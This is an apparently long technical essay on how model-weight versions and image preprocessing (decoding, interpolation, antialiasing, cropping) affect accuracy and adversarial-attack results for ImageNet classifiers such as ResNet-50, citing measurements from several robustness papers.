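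With the new recipe, ResNet-50 is more accurate than the old ResNet-152, which has 78.312%. PyTorch's *Introducing TorchVision New Multi-Weight Support API* lists old and new accuracies for 25 networks, and ResNet-50 gains the most, 4.728 points. So the ambiguity is greatest, at least in accuracy, for one of the most common targets in attack papers. If a paper counts every misclassified validation image as a success, the success rate before any attack is 23.9% with the V1 weights and 19.1% with V2.

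The label V1 marks the first weights that torchvision released for an architecture, which don't always come from the old training recipe. The V1 weights for ResNeXt-101 64×4d came from the new recipe. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have only V1 weights, from the old recipe. Torchvision also has two ResNet-50 checkpoints with weights rounded to 8-bit integers, and their accuracies are 75.92% and 80.282%.

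The default ResNet-50 depends on the library. Lucid's version is a copy of torchvision's network converted to a different framework, but it defaults to the older V1 weights, while torchvision defaults to newer ones.

### timm's weight tags

In timm, a model's full name ends with a dot and a tag for its weights. In "resnet50.ra_in1k", "ra" stands for a training recipe that distorts images at random, and "in1k" for the 1,000-category ImageNet set. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes a ResNet-50 trained on images of 224 × 224 pixels and tested at 288 × 288.

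Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes another ResNet-50 with the same number of weights but a different training recipe, taken from *ResNet strikes back* (2021). That paper offers three versions of the recipe, with 100, 300 and 600 passes over the training images. The recipe treats each of the 1,000 labels as a separate yes-or-no question instead of making them compete for one answer. Most attack code raises a loss that assumes the labels compete, so using it on this network doesn't simply reverse the training.

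The tags remove much of the ambiguity, but only if the paper reports them. When a program loads `resnet50` without a tag, the weights depend on the installed version of timm, so "ResNet-50 from timm" is no more precise than "ResNet-50 from torchvision".

### Fixed weights or current weights

torchvision's developers debated this problem in public before they released the new system. In datumbox (2021), in *[RFC] Use pretrained=True to load the best available pre-trained weights*, a torchvision contributor using that GitHub name asked what should happen to the thousands of programs that already contained `pretrained=True`. They could go on loading the old weights, or they could switch automatically to the best available.

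One argument for switching was that users would get better networks without doing anything. datumbox also pointed out that torchvision's developers had already replaced weight files under existing names several times, so `pretrained=True` had arguably always meant the current best weights. If so, even old papers that used the same line of code may have used different weights.

Most of those who replied preferred the old weights, mainly to keep research repeatable. fmassa, a member of the project, warned that after a silent switch, users could find a paper's results impossible to reproduce and not know why. Someone with an older torchvision could also run newer code and get the older network. Another commenter, voldemortX, imagined a 2021 paper and a 2022 paper that both cite torchvision's ImageNet weights, where readers can't tell that the weights differ. davidpicard saw merit in both options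 but noted that, after a switch, researchers could unknowingly report better results that came only from a better network.

PyTorch eventually offered both behaviours. `pretrained=True` still loads V1, with a warning that the option is outdated, while `DEFAULT` points to the best weights available for each architecture. PyTorch planned to remove the old option in version 0.15, but the source code still accepts it.

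In their 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues recommend using current weights by setting `weights="DEFAULT"`, because torchvision's newer ResNets were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. This helps researchers avoid outdated targets, which they may not notice if they type `pretrained=True` out of habit.

But `DEFAULT` is an alias, and PyTorch warns in a comment in its example code that the weights behind it "may change across versions". If a later torchvision release points `DEFAULT` to a third set of ResNet-50 weights, two teams could follow Wang and colleagues' advice exactly and still attack different networks. Recording the torchvision version would identify the weights, but only to a reader who looks up or installs that version.

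The alias can also confound comparisons within a single paper. Suppose a researcher loads all five standard ResNet depths with `DEFAULT` to test whether deeper networks are harder to fool. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 will have weights from the old training recipe, and ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 will have weights from the new one. Any difference between the shallow and deep networks could then come from the recipe. Using V1 weights throughout would avoid this, but the study would then test older networks.

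Part of the dispute comes from confusing the choice of network with the way a paper identifies it. Wang and colleagues have a good argument for attacking the newer weights, but a researcher can do that by specifying `IMAGENET1K_V2`. Comparisons with earlier papers may still need the V1 weights.

### Whether the newer weights are harder to attack

Wang and colleagues claim that the newer weights are more robust but give no figure. The size of the difference matters because confusing V1 with V2 can reverse a comparison between attacks if an attack's success rate differs between them, but is mostly a record-keeping error if the rate is the same.

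*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) comes closest to the experiment that would answer this. Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 ResNet-50 checkpoints that have the same architecture but were trained differently, including a baseline trained with the original recipe, torchvision's V2 checkpoint and several from timm. They ran a PGD attack on every checkpoint and report the measurements for each in an appendix. They also released the checkpoints and code, so anyone can repeat the comparison with another attack or budget.

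The main analysis, of correlations across all 48 networks, gives a reason to doubt that V2's higher accuracy makes it safer. Scores on most of the accuracy tests, which used ordinary, distorted or unusual images, rose and fell together, but accuracy under the PGD attack did not correlate with most of them. V2 was the best of the 48 on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, and beat one of timm's checkpoints by 10.4%. That result doesn't show that V2 would also resist an attacker who can compute its gradients.

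Gavrikov and Keuper gave all the networks the same preprocessing after finding published results that were not comparable because their preprocessing differed. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the weights, but some checkpoints ran with settings their developers did not choose, so the results may differ slightly from those of an attack on the complete system as released.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses torchvision's V1 and V2 weights for 20 architectures to study cases where a model with higher ImageNet accuracy performs worse on other kinds of images. The paper does not study attacks, but it shows that matched pairs of weights are available for these 20 architectures. Running 100 attack steps on 5,000 images for all 40 checkpoints would take 20 million forward and backward passes. If every network were the size of ResNet-50,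 that would be about a sixth of the computation needed to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the V1 and V2 weights in transfer attacks, either as surrogates or as targets. The nearest evidence is Li and colleagues' comparison of ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, in which changing only the surrogate's training could nearly double the targets' accuracy under attack. Those three training recipes differ in other ways than V1 and V2 do, so the size of the effect may not be the same for ResNet-50. It is still large enough that a paper should state which ResNet-50 weights it used to compute its perturbations.

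### Naming the exact file

The surest way to identify a checkpoint is by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. torchvision puts the first eight characters in the filename, as in resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth, and checks them when it downloads the file. Eight characters are enough to catch accidental mix-ups, but the full hash also protects against deliberate substitution and is easy to print in a paper.

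Naming the weights helps but does not fully identify them. When datumbox opened the discussion in November 2021, the prototype's V2 weights for ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.674%. An outside contributor then improved the training recipe, and the V2 weights now have an accuracy of 80.858%. Experiments with the prototype may therefore have used an earlier version of the V2 weights than the one torchvision distributes today.

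Even the line of code that loads the model may not identify its weights. Before the new system was ready, PyTorch showed users how to get the new weights by replacing the download address stored inside torchvision. After that change, `pretrained=True` loaded V2, but a reader who saw only that line would reasonably conclude that the attack targeted V1.

A hash identifies the weights but not the architecture they are loaded into. The original ResNet-50 and torchvision's variant, known as ResNet-50 v1.5, have weights of the same shapes because they differ only in where they apply the stride, which is set in the code rather than stored in the checkpoint. The same checkpoint will load into either design without an error, and the resulting networks can give different labels for the same image. A paper that prints the hash should also name the library and version used to build the network.

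## What decoding, rescaling and centre cropping do to an image

Two teams using the same architecture and weights can get different labels for the same unmodified photograph because their programs convert the file into the network's input differently.

### One photograph from file to input

A JPEG photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, a common size in ImageNet, usually goes through four preprocessing steps before it reaches a network that accepts 224 × 224 pixels.

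1. Decode the file. This produces 187,500 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255.
2. Rescale the photograph so that its short side is 256 pixels. Both sides shrink by a factor of about 0.683, which gives 341 × 256. (The exact width is 341.33, and the program drops the fraction.)
3. Keep the central 224 × 224 pixels. This removes 16 rows from the top and bottom and 58 or 59 columns from each side.
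4. Normalise. The program divides each value by 255, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For red these are 0.485 and 0.229, so a red value of 128 becomes about 0.07.

The centre crop keeps a square about 328 pixels a side from the original photograph. This square covers 87.5% of the height, 66% of the width and 57% of the area. An object entirely within 85 pixels of the left or right edge disappears. Rescaling reduces the roughly 107,700 original pixels in the square to 50,176. Normalisation loses no information, because anyone who knows the constants can reverse it.

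The 256-pixel short side comes from the convention of dividing the crop size by 0.875, which *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) also follows. Torchvision's newer ResNet-50 weights use a 232-pixel setting instead, which would keep 70% of the same photograph's area.

### Decoding

A JPEG file doesn't store pixels directly. The program that wrote it separated brightness from colour, divided the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 values, described each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounded the amount of each pattern. A decoder has to rebuild the pixels from these amounts. Most of the work is a calculation called the inverse discrete cosine transform:

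f(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk/16] cos[(2n + 1)πl/16]

Here F(k, l) is the stored amount of one pattern, f(m, n) is the rebuilt value at one position in the block, and k and l run from 0 to 7. The factor α is √(1/8) when its index is 0 and 1/2 otherwise.

The formula for decoding a JPEG is standard, but some libraries use a faster, slightly less accurate version, and libraries also round differently. The same file can therefore decode to slightly different pixels. Iglovikov (2026), in *From JPEG to CUDA Batch*, timed eight current image-loading pipelines, which used five JPEG decoders between them. He matched their operations as closely as the libraries allowed but warns that the pixels may still differ. His benchmark measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether these differences affect a classifier.

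### Nearest, bilinear and bicubic interpolation

Rescaling replaces one grid of pixels with another. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) divides this into four phases: locating the centre of each new pixel on the old grid, collecting the old pixels around that point, giving each one a weight and adding up the weighted values. Interpolation is the rule for choosing the weights.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a row have the values 100, 100, 200 and 200, and the centre of a new pixel falls a quarter of the way from the second to the third.

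- Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel and returns 100.
- Bilinear interpolation weights the two closest pixels by their distance and returns 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125.
- Bicubic interpolation fits a smooth curve using all four pixels. The usual weights are about −0.07, 0.87, 0.23 and −0.02, and the result is 120.3.

In an image, the same rule applies horizontally and vertically, so bilinear interpolation uses 4 pixels and bicubic uses 16. Because some of its weights are negative, bicubic interpolation can return a value outside the range of the pixel values it uses. If the row were 100, 100, 100 and 200, it would return 97.7, although the pixels on both sides of the new centre are 100. This exaggerates edges slightly and makes them look sharper.

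Two libraries can apply the same rule with different weights. The bicubic formula has a free constant, which is −0.5 in Pillow and −0.75 in OpenCV, both common Python image libraries. With OpenCV's constant, the result in the first example is 122.7.

Even nearest-neighbour interpolation can give different results in different libraries. When a program halves an image, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly midway between the centres of old ones, and libraries differ in which old pixel they copy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, shrank a black-and-white test pattern from 6 × 6 pixels to 3 × 3. Pillow returned an entirely black image and OpenCV an entirely white one. Photographs rarely contain such patterns, so the differences are usually much smaller.

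### Antialiasing

Shrinking an image creates another problem, because the new grid may be too coarse for the detail in the old one. Take a row of nine pixels with thin stripes:

0, 90, 0, 90, 0, 90, 0, 90, 0

Shrinking a row of nine pixels with values 0, 90, 0, 90, 0, 90, 0, 90, 0 to three pixels puts the new centres exactly on the second, fifth and eighth old pixels. Bilinear interpolation gives all the weight to the pixel each centre lands on, so the new row is 90, 0, 90. The four thin bright stripes have become two wide ones, a kind of false pattern called aliasing.

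Antialiasing prevents most of it by averaging over a wider area. The common method stretches the interpolation rule by the same factor as the image shrinks. Here the factor is three, so the middle new pixel is an average of five old ones, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and becomes 40. The outer two new pixels have only four old pixels within reach, so their weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and both pixels become 45. The new row, 45, 40, 45, is a nearly even grey, as the stripes would look from far away.

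This matters more the further the image shrinks. The 500 × 375 photograph shrinks by a factor of less than 1.5, so plain bilinear interpolation still uses every original pixel in the rescaled region, though unevenly. A phone photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels shrinks by a factor of almost 12, so plain bilinear interpolation would use only about 3% of its pixels.

Libraries handle antialiasing differently. In an audit published in October 2026, Shocher found that Pillow, JAX and PyTorch (with its antialiasing option on) widen the interpolation rule when they shrink an image, while scikit-image blurs the image first. OpenCV's bicubic method does neither, but its separate "area" method averages over the area each new pixel covers. To get bilinear rescaling without antialiasing in all eight pipelines, Iglovikov had to switch antialiasing off in torchvision and in DALI, NVIDIA's data-loading library.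 For Pillow, he used a general geometric transformation instead of the ordinary resize function. A paper that reports only "bilinear interpolation" therefore omits whether antialiasing was used, which affects every pixel.

### How much accuracy changes

*SysNoise* (2023) measures what happens when a network meets a different software system from the one that trained it. The experiment covered 26 ImageNet classifiers, all trained on images that DALI had prepared with its default settings. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time and measured accuracy again, with the weights fixed. They tried four decoders and up to 11 rescaling methods from Pillow and OpenCV. ResNet-50 started at 76.39% and lost the following amounts, in percentage points:

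| Change | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rescaling method | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| Conversion to a video colour format and back | 0.09 | – |
| 16-bit numbers in the network | 0.00 | – |
| 8-bit numbers in the network | 0.06 | – |
| Rounding of a pooling layer's output size | 1.24 | – |
| All combined | 3.95 | – |

A loss of 1.69 points means 845 fewer correct labels among the 50,000 validation images. The combined changes reduce ResNet-50's accuracy to 72.44%, below the unchanged ResNet-34 at 73.59%. This total drop of 3.95 points includes the effect of changes inside the network, so it can't be attributed to preprocessing alone. The changes also interact. Using 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by 0.06 points on its own, but by a further 1.09 points when added to other changes.

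Some networks are much more sensitive than others to the rescaling method. The worst method lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 2.05 points, ResNet-101 by 1.47 and the transformer ViT-Base by 0.74. MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost 9.31 points. Running several targets through the wrong preprocessing therefore lowers their accuracies by different amounts, which can distort a comparison between architectures.

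The average and largest accuracy losses in the decoder result are the same, so the decoders Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg must have given almost the same accuracy, and only DALI differed. Wang, Li and colleagues had found this pattern two years earlier. Their ResNet-50 scored between 77.38% and 77.41% with the other three decoders and 78.14% with DALI. It also reached 78.00% without DALI when they replaced Pillow's bilinear rescaling with OpenCV's. If the DALI measurements used DALI's own rescaling as well as its decoder, most of the apparent decoder effect could come from rescaling. Wang, Li and colleagues write that they kept rescaling fixed in the decoder tests, which counts against this explanation.

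In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 on images decoded by Pillow, and it scored 76.43% with either Pillow or OpenCV but 75.31% with FFmpeg. They do not explain why accuracy with FFmpeg matched the others in the earlier experiment but was more than a point lower in this one. Changing the decoder can evidently shift accuracy by anything from no measurable amount to about one point, and it isn't clear from these experiments which to expect.

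### The same word in two libraries

The evidence on rescaling is clearer. Wang, Li and colleagues trained separate copies of ResNet-50, each on images rescaled with a single method, and tested every copy on images rescaled with each of six methods. *SysNoise* includes the same results. The table below shows some of them as the percentage of images labelled correctly. The last row is for a network trained with a rescaling method chosen at random for each batch.

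| Training images | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 76.51 | 72.17 | 75.35 | 74.07 | 72.09 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 76.45 | 75.27 | 76.68 | 76.44 | 75.25 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.87 | 75.55 | 75.99 | 76.00 | 76.06 | 75.97 |
| Random mixture | 76.15 | 76.34 | 75.88 | 76.44 | 76.33 | 75.79 |

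Comparisons within a row are the most reliable, because the weights and the images stay the same. For the network trained with Pillow's bilinear method, switching to Pillow's bicubic method lowers accuracy by 0.06 points, or 30 images. Switching to OpenCV's bilinear method lowers it by 1.23 points, or 613 images. Changing the library lowers accuracy about 20 times as much as changing the interpolation method here, probably because both Pillow methods antialias and the OpenCV ones don't.

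Accuracy is higher when test images are rescaled like the training images, and better rescaling doesn't necessarily improve it. The network trained on nearest-neighbour images, which have jagged edges, does worse on Pillow's smooth bilinear images than on jagged ones. The accuracy of the network trained on a mixture stays between 75.79% and 76.44% throughout, so training can remove much of the sensitivity to rescaling.

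The best test method for a released model may also be hard to find out. Wang, Li and colleagues tested 13 pretrained networks and write that all had learned from images prepared with Pillow. Yet every one scored higher with OpenCV's bilinear method than with Pillow's. The explanation may be that the statement about training is wrong. Four MobileNetV2 networks have the same accuracies with DALI in their paper as in *SysNoise*, where the training images came from DALI. If these are the same networks, they never learned from Pillow's images at all. (The paper's average accuracies for rescaling also need correcting. For ResNet-50 it gives 66.36%, although none of the six results is below 76%. The sum has apparently been divided by seven.)

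The two papers report opposite effects of adversarial training on sensitivity to preprocessing. Wang, Li and colleagues downloaded an ordinary ResNet-50 and several adversarially trained ones from a public collection. Across the six rescaling methods, the ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 70.62% to 75.62%, a spread of 5 points. The accuracy of a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 ranged from 61.46% to 63.07%, a spread of 1.6 points. *SysNoise* reports that its own adversarially trained ResNet-50 and RegNetX lost more accuracy than ordinary versions when the decoder or rescaling method changed. The networks came from different training code, which could account for the conflict, but neither experiment isolates the cause. Researchers therefore can't assume that adversarial training makes a target's accuracy less sensitive to careless preprocessing.

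### Rescaling in several steps

Images often go through more than one rescaling, as in the transfer benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The intermediate size usually affects the final image.

With antialiased bilinear interpolation, shrinking a row of pixels to a quarter of its length in one step makes each new pixel a weighted average of eight old ones, with the central two contributing 21.9% each. Halving the row twice makes each new pixel a weighted average of ten old ones, with the central two contributing 18.75% each. The second result is blurrier, although both rows have the same length and the same function produced them.

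Shocher tested whether such differences change a classifier's label. He took 50 photographs, cropped them to 2,047 × 2,047 pixels and shrank them to 255 × 255, either directly or in five steps. He then ran torchvision's ResNet-18 on 224 × 224 crops of the results and compared the labels. With Pillow, the five-step route changed 16.7% of labels for bilinear interpolation, 6.0% for bicubic and 2.0% for Lanczos, which uses more pixels than bicubic. With OpenCV, it changed 20.7% for the area method and 28.7% for bicubic. Scikit-image's bicubic method had the highest rate, 34.0%, even though it antialiases.

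These rates compare two routes within one library, so they don't show how often Pillow and OpenCV disagree. They don't measure accuracy, since a changed label may already have been wrong. The photographs also shrank by a factor of eight, far more than most ImageNet images do. As a control, Shocher added random noise of the same overall size, which usually changed as many labels or more. For scikit-image's bicubic method, noise changed 49.6% of labels. This suggests that the network isn't unusually sensitive to rescaling, and that the differences between the two routes are large enough to change its labels. A team that stores its test images at an intermediate size should therefore report that size.

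### Why objects look smaller in testing

Cropping changes how large an object appears to the network and how much of the scene is visible. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) trace a mismatch in apparent object size to the different crops used in training and testing. In training, the program usually picks a random rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph and stretches it to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives the network many different views of each picture. In testing, it uses the fixed central crop.

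Suppose the 500 × 375 photograph contains a dog 100 pixels wide. The standard test steps shrink the dog to 68 pixels wide. In training, a square crop that covers a quarter of the photograph is about 217 pixels a side, and stretching it to 224 makes the dog 103 pixels wide. If the crop is the whole photograph, the dog is only 45 pixels wide, but smaller crops are common enough to make objects larger on average in training than in testing.

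For a square photograph, Touvron and colleagues derive the ratio

size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224

where σ² is the share of the photograph's area that the training crop covers. The average ratio is about 0.80, so an object typically appears a fifth smaller in testing. In the extreme case, when the training crop covers 8% of the area, the object appears about a third as large in testing. For a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, a similar calculation that leaves out crops too tall to fit gives an average of about 0.84.

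Convolutional networks must learn from examples to recognise the same object at different sizes. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on 224 × 224 crops with larger test images, enlarging the rescaled photograph and the crop together so that the visible part of the scene stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.0% at 256 and 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Larger inputs bring objects closer to their training size, but they also change the values that reach the last layers. At 448 pixels, the final averaging step covers a 14 × 14 grid instead of 7 × 7. After the last layers were trained further to correct for this, a ResNet-50 reached 79.8% at 320 pixels.

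Rescaling the photograph to a larger size while keeping the crop at 224 pixels would also make objects larger, but the crop would show less of the scene and might cut off part of the object. The standard steps are a compromise between object size and how much of the scene is visible, so changing the rescaled size from 256 pixels can raise or lower accuracy even when the crop size stays the same.

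### Cropping twice

A common mistake is to run these steps on images that have already been through them. For example, one person may save a test set at 224 × 224 pixels and another may load it with the standard code, which enlarges each image to 256 × 256 and keeps the central 224 × 224. The program reports no error because the result has the expected size.

Enlarging from 224 to 256 multiplies every length by 8/7, so the final crop covers 224 × 7/8 = 196 of the original 224 pixels on each side. It removes 14 pixels from every edge and keeps 77% of the area, magnified by 14%. For the 500 × 375 photograph, the first crop kept 57% of the picture, and the second leaves 44% of the original. An adversarial image saved at 224 × 224 is enlarged and cropped in the same way if the target's full preprocessing runs on it.

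The loss of clean accuracy may be small, because the magnification brings objects closer to their training size. With the average ratio of 0.80, an object that appeared a fifth too small would now appear only about 9% too small. The second crop also removes context at the edges, so some networks may gain accuracy overall and others may lose it.

This mistake affected the ImageNet-C tests in RobustBench, the public ranking of robust networks. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation photographs with added corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, already stored at 224 × 224 pixels. In May 2022, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues announced in *RobustBench* that their code had been rescaling these images to 256 × 256 and cropping them again, and that they had removed this unnecessary step. After the correction, the first and second entries in the ranking changed places.

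The announcement doesn't name the two networks or give their scores, so they may have been nearly tied. But the extra step could also have favoured one of them by weakening the corruptions. When a new pixel falls midway between two old ones, bilinear interpolation averages them. This reduces independent noise by about 29% if it happens in one direction, and by half if it happens both horizontally and vertically. A network that handled noise poorly would then have had an easier test than ImageNet-C was supposed to provide.

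## What rescaling and centre cropping do to an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small changes to pixel values, so rescaling can weaken it, just as it weakens the noise in ImageNet-C, and cropping can remove part of it. In published experiments, the effect ranges from a change of one or two percentage points in success rate to a sevenfold increase in perturbation size, and simple arithmetic accounts for much of this range.

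### Rescaling as a linear map

With the usual interpolation rules, each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, and the weights depend only on the rule and the two image sizes. Write the old pixel values as one long list x, and let M be the table of weights, with a row for each new pixel and a column for each old one. The rescaled image is then Mx. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the photograph, rescaling produces

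M(x + δ) = Mx + Mδ

Apart from rounding, rescaling an adversarial image gives the rescaled photograph plus the rescaled perturbation. Centre cropping is also linear. Each row of its matrix has a single 1, in the column of a pixel that the crop keeps, and the columns of the discarded pixels contain only zeros.

Suppose δ is a one-pixel checkerboard that raises half the pixels by 8 steps out of 255 and lowers their neighbours by 8. Every 2 × 2 block contains two raised and two lowered pixels, so if a program halves the image by averaging each block, Mδ is zero and the network receives the clean image. A checkerboard with squares of 16 × 16 pixels has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms in the original photograph, but it reaches the network with squares of 8 × 8 pixels and still changes every pixel by 8 steps.

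Nearest-neighbour interpolation, by contrast, copies the pixel at the same position in every block, so the fine checkerboard makes the whole image 8 steps lighter or darker.

Fine patterns also weaken when the image shrinks only a little. When plain bilinear interpolation reduces an image from 256 to 224 pixels, the centres of the new pixels fall at seven different positions between the old ones. The one-pixel checkerboard keeps between 0% and 73% of its strength depending on the position, averaging 24%.

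### When rescaling can strengthen a perturbation

Bilinear weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each value of Mδ is a weighted average of values of δ. If no value of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, no value of Mδ does either. Bilinear rescaling therefore cannot increase the ℓ∞ norm, and neither can nearest-neighbour rescaling.

Bicubic rescaling can increase the maximum size of a perturbation. Halfway between two old pixels, the usual bicubic weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.25. If the four perturbation values are −ε, ε, ε and −ε, every product is positive and the new value is 1.25ε. If the same happens vertically, the factor is 1.25², or about 1.56, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 in the photograph can become 12.5/255 at the network. This is a worst case, since the signs have to match the weights. Sitawarin and colleagues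 overlook it in their appendix, which describes interpolation weights as lying between 0 and 1.

### What cropping wastes

Suppose an attack spreads noise evenly over a 256 × 256 pixel image and the system keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels. If a typical change to one pixel has size s, the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation is √(256² × s²) = 256s, and the norm of the part inside the crop is 224s. The whole perturbation therefore has a norm about 256/224 = 1.14 times that of the part that has any effect.

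How much of the perturbation budget is wasted on pixels that the crop discards depends on the norm and on what the attacker can see. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing those pixels doesn't reduce the changes allowed elsewhere. A white-box attacker who includes the crop in the gradient calculation gets a gradient of zero for every discarded pixel and leaves those pixels unchanged.

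A decision-based attack has no access to the model's gradients. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, starts from an image near the point where the label changes. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, checks which copies get a different label, and uses those results to weight an average of the noise, which gives an estimate of a useful direction. Pixels discarded in preprocessing don't affect the labels, but the estimate still contains leftover random noise at those pixels.

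Sitawarin and colleagues measured the crop's effect on attacks against a ResNet-18 from timm, using 1,000 images and 5,000 queries per image. They report the average ℓ2 distance between each original image and its adversarial version. For HopSkipJump, this distance was 3.6 without preprocessing and 4.2 with the crop, close to the 4.1 that the calculation predicts. The crop raised the distances of the other untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT, by 14–15%.

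### What rescaling wastes

The same reasoning applies to rescaling. Nearest-neighbour interpolation from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224 keeps about one pixel in 21. Noise spread over the whole photograph has 1024/224 = 4.57 times the ℓ2 norm of the part that survives. This predicts a distance of 3.6 × 4.57 = 16.5, which matches the value Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones, which partly cancels independent noise. The noise in each new pixel is about 0.66 times as strong as in the old ones, so the waste factor rises to 4.57/0.66 = 6.9 and the predicted distance to 24.8. The measured distance was 25.5, about seven times the distance without preprocessing.

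The table compares these predictions with the HopSkipJump results. The last column gives results for a version of the attack that accounts for the preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | Predicted distance | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
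| Bicubic, 1,024 to 224 | 19–20 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Nearest, 512 to 224 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Bilinear, 512 to 224 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| Bicubic, 512 to 224 | 10 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Nearest, 256 to 224 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Bilinear, 256 to 224 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Bicubic, 256 to 224 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The predictions assume that a perturbation of the same size, 3.6, must reach the network and that the attack spreads its perturbation like random noise. These assumptions are crude, but for the two larger image sizes the predictions are within about 7% of every measurement. They clearly overestimate the effect of bilinear rescaling from 256 pixels.

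These figures come from attacks tuned separately for each kind of preprocessing. In their introduction, Sitawarin and colleagues give a larger distance, 28.5, for an attack through preprocessing. Their appendix lists the same number for nearest-neighbour rescaling with HopSkipJump's default step size, and tuning reduces it to 16.5. Part of the 28.5 therefore comes from a poor step size, but the sevenfold increase for bilinear rescaling remains after tuning.

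Extra queries do not make up for ignoring the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, a targeted attack, with 500 to 50,000 queries per image. The distance between the original and adversarial images levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and at every number of queries the ordinary version needed around 4.5 to 4.8 times the distance of the version adapted to the preprocessing.

### Attacks that account for the preprocessing

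The adapted attack in the table first shrinks or crops the photograph, then attacks the small image. It then calculates the smallest change to the original photograph that produces the perturbed small image. With cropping or nearest-neighbour rescaling, the remaining pixels keep their original values, so the attack recovers almost all the effectiveness lost to preprocessing.

With bilinear rescaling from 1,024 pixels, the distance falls from 25.5 to 6.0, still well above 3.6. Most of the remaining gap exists because bilinear rescaling requires a larger change to the photograph. If a new pixel falls exactly on an old one, changing it by d requires changing one old pixel by d. If it falls midway between four old pixels, the smallest sufficient change is to alter all four by d, which has an ℓ2 norm of 2d. Averaged over the positions that occur here, a perturbation spread evenly over the small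 image becomes about 1.57 times as large in the photograph, which predicts a distance of 5.7. Bilinear rescaling therefore makes the attack somewhat harder, even for an attacker who knows exactly how the image is rescaled, if ε measures changes to the original photograph.

Attacking the small image isn't always better than ignoring the preprocessing, although Sitawarin and colleagues say it is. In their own results for bilinear rescaling from 256 pixels, the attack on the small image needed a change of 6.1 to the original, while the attack that ignored the preprocessing needed 5.1. The smallest change to the small image isn't necessarily the smallest change to the original, and at this size that mismatch outweighs the benefit of attacking the small image. Their second method, offered for such cases, searches in the original photograph but favours changes that survive the preprocessing, and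 it needed a change of 3.4.

They claim in their abstract that adapted attacks work as well as attacks on the network alone. Their results support this for a crop or a nearest-neighbour rescaling, but not for the usual steps in sequence. When they tested targeted QEBA on a pipeline that rescaled images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded them to 8 bits, the ordinary attack needed a distance of 122.4 and the adapted one 97.9, compared with 19.1 for the network alone.

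### Transfer attacks and the target's own preprocessing

Transfer attacks lose much less effectiveness when the images are preprocessed. Li and colleagues computed adversarial images on ResNet-50 using the iterated gradient-sign attack with ε = 8/255, then tested them in two ways. The target networks' average accuracy was 86.16% when they fed the images in directly, as several earlier papers had done, and 87.79% when they restored each target's own preprocessing.

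Li and colleagues had chosen 5,000 images that every target labels correctly, so these accuracies correspond to success rates of 13.84% and 12.21%. Restoring the preprocessing lowered the success rate by 1.63 percentage points, or about 82 successes per target, which is a small absolute change but 12% of the attack's successes. They report similar effects with other surrogates and attacks, and conclude that skipping the preprocessing makes the targets look more vulnerable than they are.

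Some of those lost successes may not have been caused by the attack. If the team selected its images using each target's normal preprocessing, feeding the images in directly changes the network's input even without an attack. A network may mislabel some clean images for this reason alone, and the test would count those errors as successful attacks.

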